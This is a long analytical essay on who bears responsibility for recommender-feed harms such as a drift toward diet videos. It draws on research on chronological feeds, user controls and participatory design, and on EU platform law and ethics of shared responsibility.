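A user can replace a ranked feed with a chronological one instead of correcting it video by video. Academics working with Meta tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. People who moved to a chronological feed used the platforms less. They also saw less uncivil content, less like-minded content and more political content, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025). The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

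Gauthier and colleagues saw two possible explanations for this result. Ranking might have no political effect, or it might have effects that last after someone switches it off. To find out which was right, they ran an experiment on X in 2023 without the company's involvement. They paid users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, and 4,965 people completed the study.

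Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved users' opinions to the right. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or well-being.

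The accounts people follow help explain the difference. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since one had opted out of the default and the other had not. Switching was randomized within each group, so comparisons within a group are sound, but the comparison between groups is less certain.

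The follow list matters for user agency regardless of politics. A user who turns off ranking after a year on X still sees posts from accounts that the ranking helped her choose. She also sees posts that her friends found in their own ranked feeds and reposted. She could unfollow accounts one by one, but she may not know which ones she would have followed without the ranking.

A chronological feed has the advantage that anyone can understand it. The newest post comes first, and unfollowing an account has an obvious effect. That improves perceptual agency, and behavioural agency to some extent. But she cannot set this feed to show less dieting and more comedy, or to put a friend's monthly post above a shop's ten posts a day. The firm has replaced one rule she could not adjust with another. She can now refuse personalised ranking, but she still has little say in how a ranked feed would work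 if she wanted one.

Changing what a ranking favours may also affect users more than removing the ranking. In another independent experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed. This changed how participants felt about the opposing political side, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* describes the effects as stronger than those in the Meta studies. The experiment did not give participants more agency, because the researchers chose the goal, but it suggests that letting users change the aims of a ranking could have effects that letting them turn it off does not. Later sections return to prototypes of such controls.

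### Two readings of low uptake

People may ignore controls because they are content with what they have. The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial* reported that Mosseri gave this explanation for Take a Break, telling the court that "most teens didn't want it". Or people may want a control but be unable to find it, or discover that it does not work. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reported Volichenko's testimony that few people used Quiet Mode, which silences Instagram's notifications at night, because it was hard to find. Its use reached 8.7%. Neither witness was neutral, since Mosseri runs Instagram and Volichenko left Meta because of a conflict with his values.

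Uptake figures alone are not enough to choose between these readings, because people tend to keep default settings. The 1.8% uptake is therefore weak evidence that teenagers did not want a reminder, just as 97% keeping the default restrictions is weak evidence that they wanted restrictions.

Polls are also inconclusive. The Brussels Times reported that in a poll released by campaigners, 55% of respondents in the EU expressed significant discomfort with behavioural profiling. But respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and a person can dislike profiling and still enjoy the feed it produces.

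A firm could get much better evidence from an A/B test. Suppose 2% of users have switched on a control that sits deep in a menu. The firm moves it to the main screen for a random group and adds a sentence explaining what it does. If use rises only to 3%, most people are probably content. If it rises to 25% and stays there, the control was hidden. If it rises to 25% and falls back within a month, people may have found the control useless or just been curious. The firm could find out by checking whether the control changed their feeds and asking them why they stopped using it.

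Platforms have already tried some of these changes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* lists introducing controls when people join, prompting people during a session, and placing a control on every item. Platforms therefore probably have some of the evidence needed to answer the question.

The public evidence points to different answers for different controls. YouTube's "Not interested" button looked nearly useless in 2022, because people who pressed it kept getting most of what they had rejected. TikTok's version can work well, but it is awkwardly placed, so people may be unable to find it. Take a Break is harder to classify. Teenagers had to switch it on themselves, which favours Volichenko's explanation. But Meta's lawyer established that someone who opens Instagram often but briefly each day would never trigger the reminder, so some teenagers who left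 it off would have gained nothing by turning it on.

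## What it means to share responsibility

Suppose the woman whose TikTok feed has filled with diet videos never finds the "Not Interested" button. She, the designers, the firm and a regulator could each have done something about her feed, so each can blame the other three. Saying that they share responsibility does not settle who should have acted.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political scientist, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming the organisation as a whole, and he thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He later observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who publicly "takes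 responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else who was responsible. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did.

Later definitions are stricter. *Governing online platforms* (Helberger, Pierson and Poell, 2018) uses one from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues (2012), who define the problem of many hands as a "morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility". In a later book, van de Poel and others apply the term to cases where a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. TU Delft's engineering course *The Problem of Many Hands* gives an example in which the actions of four people together expose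 a cleaner to a new material that causes cancer on contact with washing powder. The cleaner dies, and none of the four is individually responsible for the death.

Many people contribute to a recommender system too. An engineer trained the model that predicts watching, a manager approved the weights, a designer placed the button, creators made the videos, and the woman watched them. But it is easier to assign responsibility here than in the cleaner's case, because several of the excuses are poor. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the common ones. The engineer might say that somebody else would have built the same model. If that excused the engineer, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and nobody could be responsible. The manager might say that no one could have foreseen what would happen to this particular woman. Thompson replies that an executive only needs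 to have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. The designer might claim to have had no choice, but this usually means that somebody else fixed the options, and the designer is still responsible for choosing among them.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps no individual is responsible for how young women feel about their bodies, but somebody decided to put "Not Interested" behind a long press, and the firm's records may show who.

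People decide what a feed's model predicts and how much each prediction counts, though a firm might say that the algorithm chose the video. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps people see around new AI systems are either problems of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome, or questions about whether a group can be a responsible agent. Feeds fit the many-hands description well because people make the decisions behind them.

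These arguments justify assigning some responsibility to individuals, but not all of it. Thompson concedes that even if everyone gets a fair share of blame, the total blame can be much smaller than the harm.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for a harm that has happened, while forward-looking responsibility means having the task of bringing about or preventing something in the future. A lifeguard has forward-looking responsibility throughout a shift, but has backward-looking responsibility only if a swimmer comes to harm.

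*The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility for safety in synthetic biology, explains that blame normally requires wrongdoing, and that failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility can count as wrongdoing. If nobody at a firm has the job of checking whether feeds are filling up with diet videos, it is hard to blame any one employee for not checking. Once somebody has that job, they are at fault if they don't check. Assigning tasks in advance is therefore one way to close the gap that van de Poel and colleagues describe.

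Forward-looking duties also need less evidence than blame does. To blame TikTok for a woman's illness, we would have to show that her feed contributed to it, and the research on TikTok and eating disorders is still inconclusive. A plausible risk is enough to justify a duty to make "Not Interested" easy to find, because doing so takes little effort. More burdensome duties need better evidence, particularly if they would require removing videos that other users enjoy.

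### Neither host nor editor

European law traditionally treated a company that carries other people's material as either a host or an editor. A host stored the material and, under the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, was not liable for illegal content if it was neutral and took the content down once it knew about it. An editor chose what to publish and was fully responsible for it. The Digital Services Act has since taken over the exemption for hosts.

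TikTok does far more than store videos, because it decides which of millions reach a particular person. But it does not commission diet videos or approve each one as a newspaper editor would. Helberger and colleagues add that users partly control what circulates through what they upload, share and read, so holding the platform responsible for everything would also misrepresent the facts.

Courts have found it hard to say when a service that ranks things is neutral. *The post-editorial control era* (Van Drunen, 2020) contrasts two rulings by the EU's highest court. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the court suggested that a marketplace becomes less neutral when it promotes its users' offers. In *Google France*, Google's advertising service could still qualify as a host even though it ordered results partly by payment. The legal scholar Christina Angelopoulos reconciles the rulings by proposing that a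 company stays neutral when it sets general criteria, but not when it intervenes over a specific item. On that reading, a firm could remain neutral while choosing ranking weights that fill somebody's feed with diet videos, because weights are general criteria.

Both roles also concern individual items, whereas the problem with the body-image feed is accumulation. Most diet videos are legal, and one may do no harm, but being shown forty in an evening can. Nobody is to blame for that merely because they made or hosted one of the videos.

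Van Drunen divides editorial control into producing content, publishing it and organising it. Media law used to treat organising as part of publishing. But when there is far more content than anyone can watch, whoever organises it largely decides what finds an audience. In 2018 the EU revised its law on television and online video, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, to give video-sharing platforms duties based on this organisational control. Platforms must take some measures themselves and give uploaders and viewers tools, such as parental controls and a way to flag harmful videos. Organisational control describes TikTok's role better than "host" or "editor" does, but van Drunen notes that the directive does not fully address the responsibilities that come with algorithmic ranking.

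### Cooperative responsibility

Helberger and colleagues propose an alternative called cooperative responsibility, in which platforms, users and public institutions divide the work of protecting public values according to their capacities, resources and knowledge. The division also depends on incentives and efficiency, so it varies from one sector to another.

Their three case studies were Uber, harmful content on social media, and the diversity of what people see there. In these cases users' conduct often affects other people, as when a driver discriminates against a disabled passenger or a reader spreads a false story. The woman with the diet videos is the person her feed affects most. She has not wronged anyone by watching, so her share of responsibility can only sensibly mean helping to change the feed, not being blamed for it.

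Helberger and colleagues divide responsibility by drawing on the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, who described a common intuition that whoever has the power, capacity and resources to help solve a social problem has a responsibility to do so. By the same principle, it is fair to hold users responsible, for the past or the future, only when they have enough capacity, knowledge and freedom, which vary from person to person.

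Users are less responsible for what they see when their capacity, knowledge or freedom to act is limited. People in Mozilla's study who pressed YouTube's "Not interested" button could do little to change their feeds that way. Some users don't know that watching a video counts for more than liking it, and a teenager whose whole class uses Instagram has limited freedom to leave. But an adult who knows about TikTok's more effective button and never presses it has less reason to complain about getting too many cooking videos.

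Taken alone, these limits would let a firm leave its users free of blame but unable to act. Helberger and colleagues therefore argue that platforms are obliged to create the conditions in which users can do their part. One way is to teach them, as eBay does with tutorials for sellers on taking pictures and on legal issues. Another is to change the design, for instance by offering a choice of ranking methods. Van Drunen calls it "window dressing" to provide tools without making sure that people can learn to use them. On Fahlquist's account, institutions can reasonably expect more of individuals the more they have done themselves, so TikTok would have to make its button visible before it could fairly blame users for not pressing it.

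*Responsibility and the recursion problem* describes a weaker and a stronger version of a similar idea in health care. In the weaker version, we should avoid holding people responsible in ways that reduce their ability to act responsibly later. In the stronger one, we should also help them make better choices, even if they still bear some of the consequences of past ones. In a recommender system, that help might include asking a user recovering from an eating disorder whether she wants to stop seeing a topic, instead of waiting for her to find the setting.

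Governments set the framework. They give platforms targets, monitor compliance and intervene if necessary. Helberger and colleagues propose four steps:

1. The parties agree on which public values are at stake.
2. Each party accepts that it has a role.
3. They deliberate publicly about how to advance those values.
4. They turn the result into regulations, codes of conduct, terms of use and technology.

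The third step looks the weakest, because it relies on firms to negotiate openly with people who know much less than they do. Uber, one of Helberger and colleagues' own examples, refused to tell New York City when and where it dropped off passengers. Its free traffic-data service also omitted where people start and end most of their trips, which helped Uber keep an advantage in negotiations with cities.

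### Prospective design responsibility

The problem of many hands also arises within each firm. Thompson observed that people who know about a defect in an organisation may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. According to George Volichenko, his team at Meta had the knowledge but not the power in the dispute over Take a Break.

Thompson's remedy is prospective design responsibility, which means making particular people responsible for how an organisation works from now on. Investigators first examine a past failure to separate individual mistakes from structural faults. The organisation then appoints overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, they can be blamed for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. Thompson thinks this requires new offices, not extra duties for people in existing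 jobs. He admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but these have "more precisely defined responsibilities".

The overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is hard. Thompson points out that the best inside knowledge often comes from years of friendship with colleagues. An outside auditor of a platform might never hear about a revealing experiment, while an employee who ran it might depend for promotion on the people it embarrasses.

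Helberger and colleagues apply the same idea to platform design. An app's design distributes tasks to its users, much as laws and procedures distribute tasks within an institution. For example, a "Not Interested" button gives users a way to influence their feeds, but only if they can find it. Firms also divide responsibility through their terms of use, though not necessarily fairly.

### Grounds for dividing the work

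The ability to help is not enough to decide who should do what, because too many parties have it. Friends, schools and app stores could all help the woman with her feed. In *Responsibility for Platform Problems*, a thesis on Uber and Airbnb, Wals (2024) argues that we need further principles to decide who has a particular duty, and that how much each principle matters depends on the case. Five grounds are relevant to the body-image feed: who caused the harm, who knew about it, who profits from it, who can most easily prevent it, and who consented.

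The firm's weights and the woman's watching both helped to put diet videos at the top of her feed, so a test of causation, like the rule that polluters pay, picks out both parties. Thompson argues that singling out one cause as important often takes a judgement about what we expect of people. We don't expect a viewer to suppress her curiosity for the sake of a prediction model, but we can expect a firm to check what its weights do. Wals likewise counts only wrongful contributions, which rules out the woman's watching. Designers contributed if they made the control hard to find, and regulators contributed only by failing to act.

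The parties also know different things. The woman knows her own feed, and the firm can see the pattern across users. Designers may know how few users find the button. Regulators mostly depend on what firms disclose and researchers discover. If responsibility depended only on knowledge, Meta, which studied what vulnerable teenagers saw on Instagram, would owe more than a rival that had deliberately avoided finding out. Thompson avoids this perverse result by accepting ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

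Those who profit from a harm may owe something even if they did nothing wrong. The firm earns advertising revenue from longer sessions, and some creators gain as well. However, *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* criticises the move from making polluters pay to making beneficiaries pay. This objection matters little for the firm, which both sets the weights and profits from them, but more for someone who makes sensible exercise videos and gains viewers from a drift she cannot control. Profit also seems a better reason to make someone pay for a remedy than to let them design it.

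The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's test, as Wals summarises it, gives the duty to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a million users each mark five unwanted videos a day, at six seconds per video. That takes each user about three hours a year, or three million hours in total. If 50 employees could detect and correct the drift by working 1,800 hours each, they would need 90,000 hours, about 3% of the users' total. These invented figures leave out lost advertising revenue and the harm to people whose favourite fitness videos disappear by mistake. But the employees' work would not grow in proportion to the number of users, so when many people have the same problem, the firm will often be able to avoid it at a lower cost than they can.

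The user, however, can say in six seconds that she wants no diet videos, whereas the firm would have to infer this from her behaviour and might get it wrong. Calabresi's test therefore supports dividing the work, with the user stating what she wants and the firm making sure that her statement has an effect.

Consent is the ground for responsibility that most favours firms, because the woman installed the app and accepted its terms. But she had little way of knowing how finishing one video would change next week's feed, so she hardly agreed to the drift. Her consent would count for more if TikTok had shown her how the feed was changing and she had chosen to keep it. Designers, executives and officials have also agreed to do jobs that carry duties, though Wals treats such roles as a separate ground for responsibility.

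| Ground | User | Designers | Firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the drift | Partly, without fault | Partly, through the controls | Largely, through the weights | Only by inaction |
| Knew about it | In her own feed | Perhaps, from use of the controls | Could see it across users | Little without disclosure |
| Profits from it | No, though she may enjoy some videos | Indirectly, through wages | Yes, from advertising | No |
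| Can prevent it cheaply | By saying what she wants | By moving the button | By changing the ranking | By making one rule for all firms |
| Consented | To the terms, hardly to the drift | To the job | To running the service | To a public role |

Every ground gives the firm a substantial duty, but the grounds conflict more over the other parties. A defender of the firm could argue from the user's consent that she bears most of the burden, but if duties depend on how burdensome they are, she has only the small task of stating a preference. Designers have some duty because of what they built and what they know, but they gain little from longer sessions and may lack the authority to change anything. The regulator did not create the drift and does not profit from it, so anyone looking for culprits would probably overlook it. Its duty comes from its power. A firm that gives up some viewing time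 to improve its feed may lose users to a rival, but a regulator can require both firms to make the change.

### When everyone is responsible

Sharing responsibility may mean that nobody acts. Wals quotes the political philosopher David Miller's warning that people may "hang back in the hope that someone else will step in first". Thompson found a similar weakness in the report of the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks. The commission chose not to blame individuals, and the most prominent failure it identified was a "failure of imagination". Thompson thought this gave reformers little guidance, since presumably everyone should be more imaginative.

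The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has a gap of this sort. It requires parental controls but, as van Drunen points out, does not explicitly specify what platforms must do when parents leave them unused. A child could then watch a video the controls were meant to block, while the platform says that it supplied the tool and the parent says that nobody mentioned it.

Calling responsibility shared can also help the most powerful party avoid its own share. Platforms write the terms of use and design the controls, so they can give users tasks without giving them much power. Uber initially denied responsibility for problems such as unfair treatment of passengers by describing itself as a technology company, not a transport provider. Van Drunen warns that platforms can hide reporting buttons or make them ambiguous, then use people's reports to justify their own moderation decisions. Chater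 and Loewenstein similarly accuse BP of using the idea of a personal carbon footprint to shift responsibility onto individuals.

These objections are convincing against vague proposals, but shares of responsibility can be unequal, specific and enforceable. Giving one party a duty also need not reduce anyone else's. A driver's duty to obey the speed limit does not weaken the manufacturer's duty to fit working brakes, and a user's responsibility to say what she wants does not weaken the firm's duty to act on it. Compensation is different. When a court divides damages between two parties, each pays less, so a firm has good reason to emphasise the user's share.

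To meet the objections, a proposal must specify:

- who has each task, including which office within a firm;
- what they must do, in terms that an outsider can check;
- what information and authority they will have;
- who monitors them, and what happens if they fail;
- what the other parties must do if one of them does nothing.

A proposal to share responsibility is better if it specifies who must do what and who enforces it than if it says only that "platforms and users share responsibility for healthy feeds." For example, it might require TikTok's head of recommendations to measure every three months how many users know about the "Not Interested" button and how much pressing it changes their feeds. If fewer than half knew about it, TikTok would have to move the button to the main screen. A regulator could inspect the data and fine the company. TikTok would have to look for harmful patterns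 in what it showed a user even if she never pressed the button.

Lawmakers have already accepted that offering people a choice does not necessarily reduce a company's duties. EU law used to regulate on-demand video services more lightly than broadcasters, partly because on-demand viewers had more choice over what to watch. A 2018 revision removed most of that difference. Van Drunen suggests by analogy that platforms may have to do more to protect children while families are not using the controls.

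Helberger and colleagues are less specific. They name the parties and describe their roles, but leave most of the tasks to public deliberation. Some of that flexibility is justified, because a duty to move one button becomes useless when the firm redesigns the app. Somebody therefore has to keep the duties up to date, and van Drunen wants academics and civil society groups to take part so that firms and regulators do not decide the duties alone.

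## What designers are said to owe users

A designer who wants to help the woman with the diet videos has to know which explanations and controls she would find useful. Wu and colleagues tried to find out by designing controls they thought users lacked and asking 19 people to try them.

### A mock-up based on TikTok

They built a clickable mock-up that looked like TikTok on a desktop computer. They call it a "provotype", short for provocative prototype, because they wanted to start a discussion rather than finish a product. Participants could scroll through simulated posts, open menus and drag sliders, but the mock-up had no working recommender system.

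One group of features let users see and control how the system used their data. Users could set sliders for how much weight the system gave to their demographics, searches, interactions (such as likes and viewing time), declared interests and social connections. A coloured icon on each post showed which kind of data had contributed most to its being recommended. Users could also tell the system to favour recent or older behaviour, and a "Data Diary" logged how their actions had changed their recommendations.

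Two other features dealt with discovery. "Adventure" mixed in random posts, in a proportion the user chose. "Disruption" used her data to find posts that challenged her usual interests or beliefs, and showed them at a rate between one post in fifty and every post. The last feature, "Personal Modes", let her save groups of settings under names such as Focus or Relaxing and switch between them from the feed.

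Before trying the mock-up, participants rated the recommender systems they already used on a scale from 1 to 5. Eleven of the 19 disagreed that these systems explained their recommendations well, and seven suspected apps of listening to their conversations. Each participant then explored and rated the mock-up during a 75-minute video call with a researcher. The mock-up averaged 4.63 for transparency, compared with 2.95 for existing systems, and 4.51 for control, compared with 2.77. When asked which single feature they would keep, 14 participants chose either Adventure or Personal Modes.

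Participants rated the interface 4.51 out of 5 for control, although its sliders did not change any feed. They were rating what they imagined it would do and comparing that with real apps whose faults they knew. Having a researcher present may also have made them more generous. Their average age was 28, most were students, and nine had academic or professional experience of topics such as privacy or AI transparency. The study is therefore better evidence of what people like them want from a feed than of whether these features would provide it.

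Two participants said that knowing the features existed would make them trust a platform more, even if they never used the features or weren't sure they worked. This is worrying because a firm could earn that trust with controls that give users little real influence.

### Explanation without control

The Data Diary divided participants more than most features did. Five found it especially informative, and some compared it to keeping a journal or tracking their spending. But five felt uneasy about being watched, and five complained that they could not do anything with the records, such as deleting an entry to stop it affecting their feed.

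One participant said that information alone creates an "illusion of control". It reassures users because the platform no longer seems to be hiding anything, but learning what is happening without being able to change it is frustrating. Another thought that records users cannot edit might make them feel more watched.

Suppose the woman with the diet videos could see in a diary that finishing three of them on Monday had doubled the share of dieting content in her feed. She would have gained perceptual agency. But if she could not delete Monday's entries, they would keep affecting her recommendations even though she understood how.

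A designer who offers many controls may also mislead people by drawing their attention away from things they cannot change. A participant in the same study said that having so many settings made her think less about whether the company sold her data and more about how to adjust her feed.

Wu and colleagues' findings suggest four duties for designers:

- Pair each explanation with a control. A label that tells someone why she is seeing a video should also let her change that reason.
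- Show what each adjustment does. Participants felt more in control when their actions had quick, visible results.
- Put controls in the feed. Few participants explored the settings of their existing apps, and one did not know they existed.
- Layer the controls. Seven participants wanted a simple version for everyone, with detailed settings behind it for those who cared.

Five of the 19 participants argued that users alone should not bear the burden. One said that ethical designers and developers were "essentially responsible for building these" features, and three wanted regulators to put pressure on companies. One also compared users to children, which raises the problem of paternalism. This minority opinion does not establish that designers have a duty. A better reason to think they do is that they can often build these features with little effort, while users cannot build them at all.

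### A platform with working controls

Fabbri's *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a short-video platform with working controls. Fabbri and collaborators filled it with 39,296 short videos from YouTube, sorted into 220 topics, and gave users three levels of control. At the low level, users could like or dislike a video, give it one to five stars, or say why they disliked it. At the medium level, they could see their ten favourite topics in a pie chart and adjust each with a slider. At the high level, they could decide how many videos in each batch of ten came from a personalised algorithm instead of a list of popular videos, and how much that algorithm explored new topics.

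The platform keeps a score for the user's interest in each topic. After a batch, it updates the score for each video she has rated or watched more than half of:

new score = (0.9 × old score) + (0.1 × rating × how strongly the video belongs to the topic)

One star counts as −2, two stars as −1, three as 0.5, four as 1 and five as 2. If the user gives no stars or thumbs, the score is based on how much of the video she watched. Watching at least three quarters counts as 1, and watching between half and three quarters counts as 0.5.

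Suppose a user's score for dieting is 0.40 and she finishes a video that is entirely about dieting. Without a rating, her score rises to (0.9 × 0.40) + (0.1 × 1 × 1) = 0.46. If she also gives the video one star, the rating replaces the evidence from watching, and her score falls to 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16. She could instead reject dieting as a topic, which would halve her score to 0.20. The platform then rescales all her scores. So a user who cannot resist watching can still object effectively, because the designers decided that an objection should override a completed view.

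Fabbri recruited 40 people to try the platform and analysed data from 33, all but one of whom were aged 20 to 30. Twenty-four said that the controls helped them understand how the recommendations worked, and 27 were willing to use them. But participants used the controls slightly less as the session went on. On-screen prompts increased use during the two rounds in which they appeared, but then it declined again. The topic sliders were the second most popular control because they let participants adjust recommendations directly, but also the most disliked because they took more effort than pressing a thumb button. About 30% of participants were dissatisfied with their ability to control what they saw.

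Fabbri then revised the platform and tested it on 20 people in the EU, each of whom saw 70 videos. The new version separated "like" from "show more", so that people could show they appreciated a video without asking for more like it. Sixteen of the 20 said this made them feel more in control. Fifteen said they understood how the recommendations worked, and 13 felt able to influence them directly. However, only nine agreed that the controls overall had helped them avoid unwanted videos, and only eight agreed that they had seen more of what they preferred. Answers about particular buttons were more favourable.

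Seven of the ten participants guided by a researcher gave mostly positive answers to the general questions, compared with three of the ten who worked alone. The guidance may have taught them to use the controls, or they may have wanted to please the researcher. Either way, a commercial app could not give every user a personal guide.

These studies were small and had no comparison group using the same platform without the controls. The platform was also less accurate than a commercial one, and in the first study, participants who felt a lack of control most often blamed the quality of the videos. The results are still a useful check on Wu and colleagues' high ratings, because participants had a real feed to judge. Many still felt empowered, but fewer than half thought they got a better selection of videos.

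### Letting the user change a weight

Fabbri's revised platform also let users choose how strongly viewing time changed their profile, including not at all. A designer could go further and let users change the ranking formula. In the earlier example of the three invented videos, with their original weights of 10, 5 and 5, the designer could give the woman a slider for the weight on watching.

| Weight on watching | "What I eat in a day" | Comedy sketch | Pottery lesson | Order |
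|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.15 | 6.00 | 5.25 | Diet, comedy, pottery |
| 6 | 4.35 | 4.20 | 3.85 | Diet, comedy, pottery |
| 4 | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.15 | Comedy, pottery, diet |
| 2 | 1.55 | 2.40 | 2.45 | Pottery, comedy, diet |

The slider works, but she may not find that out. The diet video stays in first place until the weight drops below 5.4, so if she lowers it from 10 to 6, she sees the same order as before and may reasonably conclude that the slider is useless. A designer could prevent this by showing the next few videos and rearranging them as she moves the slider.

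The slider also demotes videos she watches with interest along with those she watches against her better judgement. A history documentary that she is likely to finish (0.65) but unlikely to like (0.05) or share (0.02) would score 6.85 with a weight of 10 on finishing, which puts it second, just behind the diet video. With a weight of 2, it would score 1.65 and fall below both comedy and pottery. She wanted fewer diet videos, but she would lose documentaries as well. It would be easier for her to say what she wants.

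### Asking in ordinary language

Several large platforms began to let users do this in 2025 and 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a feature called "Your Algorithm". It started with short videos in the US and by June 2026 covered the whole app in English. Users can tap an icon to see an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations, and type in what they want more or less of. A post recommended because of one of these topics may carry a label such as "From Running", which users can press to update their preferences.

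This comes close to what Wu and colleagues' participants asked for, because users can reach the explanation and the control together while browsing. A reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* found that the feed seemed to adjust surprisingly quickly, though it labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Users cannot ask for fewer advertisements.

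Threads, Meta's text-based app, takes requests more publicly. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of. The app adjusts her feed for three days, and other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds. This suits someone following a basketball game, but a woman recovering from an eating disorder would have to tell the public what she was trying to avoid, and repeat the request every three days to keep it in effect.

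YouTube has a text box labelled "Tell us in your own words", Android Authority reported. In an early test, a prompt changed recommendations in the existing Home feed, according to Social Media Today. YouTube's help pages now describe a version, available in English in the US, in which a prompt creates a separate feed that the user can open from the Home screen. She can therefore describe the feed she wants and still see unwanted diet videos when she opens the app. The feature also requires an active viewing history, heise online reported, so someone who has switched off her history to avoid profiling cannot use it.

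X has been slower than its owner, Elon Musk, promised. In September 2025 he said that by November or December users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, X's chatbot (Tubefilter, 2025). In April 2026 X instead gave paying subscribers timelines on more than 75 set topics, along with a tool for temporarily hiding topics in the main feed (MacRumors, *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users*, 2026). A video that June showed a timeline that responds to free-form prompts, but it was still a prototype (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026).

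Requests in ordinary language are hard to combine with a normal recommender because it predicts what a user will do with one item, whereas a request such as "funny but not mean" may apply to thousands of items. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a method in which a language model simulates how the user would judge particular items given her request, while the system still uses engagement predictions.

Suppose the woman types "less dieting, more crafts", and a language model rates how well each of the three videos fits her request, giving 0 to the diet video, 0.5 to the comedy sketch and 1 to the pottery lesson. The system multiplies each rating by a new weight and adds the result to the video's original score. If the weight is 1, the scores are 7.15, 6.50 and 6.25, and the diet video still comes first. If it is 4, they are 7.15, 8.00 and 9.25, and the pottery lesson comes first. The model's ratings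 are the same in both cases, so how much her request matters depends on the weight, which she does not see.

Small studies suggest that people like such controls. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for film lovers, reported feeling more in control and more satisfied with the *CTRL-Rec* method than with traditional controls. But people may not foresee everything their request should cover, such as whether "less dieting" includes a friend's marathon training or a recipe for soup. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an interview that helps users find such gaps before building a feed for them on the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to ones based on descriptions they had written themselves. A designer who provides only an empty text box therefore leaves users with the difficult task of finding these gaps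 on their own.

Interviews take time, though. *PILOT* (2025), which compares ways of controlling feeds, notes that pressing "not interested" is easy but does not show whether the user objects to the topic, the author or the tone. Controls that capture the reason require more work from the user. A sensible design would offer a quick button for most occasions and a short conversation for users who want to change their feeds substantially.

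Neither Instagram nor Meta published figures on the use or effect of these features when announcing them. Social Media Today predicted that most people would ignore Instagram's version, as they have ignored many other settings. That is plausible, but an icon in the feed is easier to find than a setting deep in a menu. Outsiders could measure the features' effect with automated accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did for TikTok's older button.

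### What a designer can decide

Designers know better than almost anyone how a control works and where users fail to find it. That knowledge supports a duty to act, provided they also have the power to.

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) uses "designers" to include the engineers and researchers who develop a recommender. Designers typically start with an idea, which may come from their own experience, research on users, marketing or a legal requirement. They test it on existing data, sometimes show it to a small group of users, and then run an A/B test that measures things such as clicks, viewing time or purchases. They have a great deal of power over users, because they choose the options and users only react to them. They have much less power over the company, whose business units help set the goals.

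The four duties therefore require different amounts of authority. A designer can often write a clearer explanation, group the settings sensibly or draw a preview of the next few videos. Moving "Not Interested" to the main screen may need a manager's approval. Raising the weight on a typed request from 1 to 4 could reduce viewing time across the platform, and few designers could make that decision alone. George Volichenko's team at Meta ran into this limit in the dispute over Take a Break.

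Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about such conflicts, arguing that giving users more agency builds trust and can serve a company's interests. Their evidence is that participants said they would be more willing to use a platform like the mock-up. That would probably not persuade a manager whose A/B test showed a fall in viewing time, although a test lasting a few weeks could miss a slow gain in loyalty.

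Professional codes give designers something to appeal to when they disagree with an employer. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, members must avoid harm and report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. But the society has little power over its members. It can expel them, but nobody needs to be a member to design a feed, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence has to stop practising. A company can also legally overrule a designer who cites the code.

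Designers with limited power owe users less, but on Thompson's view of people who choose among fixed options, they still owe something. A junior designer who cannot change the ranking can still test whether people find a button, report the result to someone with authority, and refuse to describe a weak control as a strong one. That refusal matters most, because people gave high ratings to sliders that did nothing. A head of product who chooses which metrics decide an A/B test owes considerably more.

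### Designing with users

Ekstrand and colleagues propose designing recommenders together with the people they affect, including creators as well as users. This method, called participatory design, grew out of a Scandinavian movement for workplace democracy. Early projects helped trade unions influence the technology their members had to use.

Users can participate in design to different degrees. A company consults people when it asks for their opinions, and involves them when they can contribute more substantially to decisions. In fuller participation, they guide the design and may help set the agenda. The fullest form is co-production, where they have an equal say over goals and outcomes, which for a recommender would include whether to launch it. Ekstrand and colleagues also distinguish the power to use a finished product from power over how it is made. Every control described above, from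 the Data Diary to Dear Algo, gives users only the power to use a finished product.

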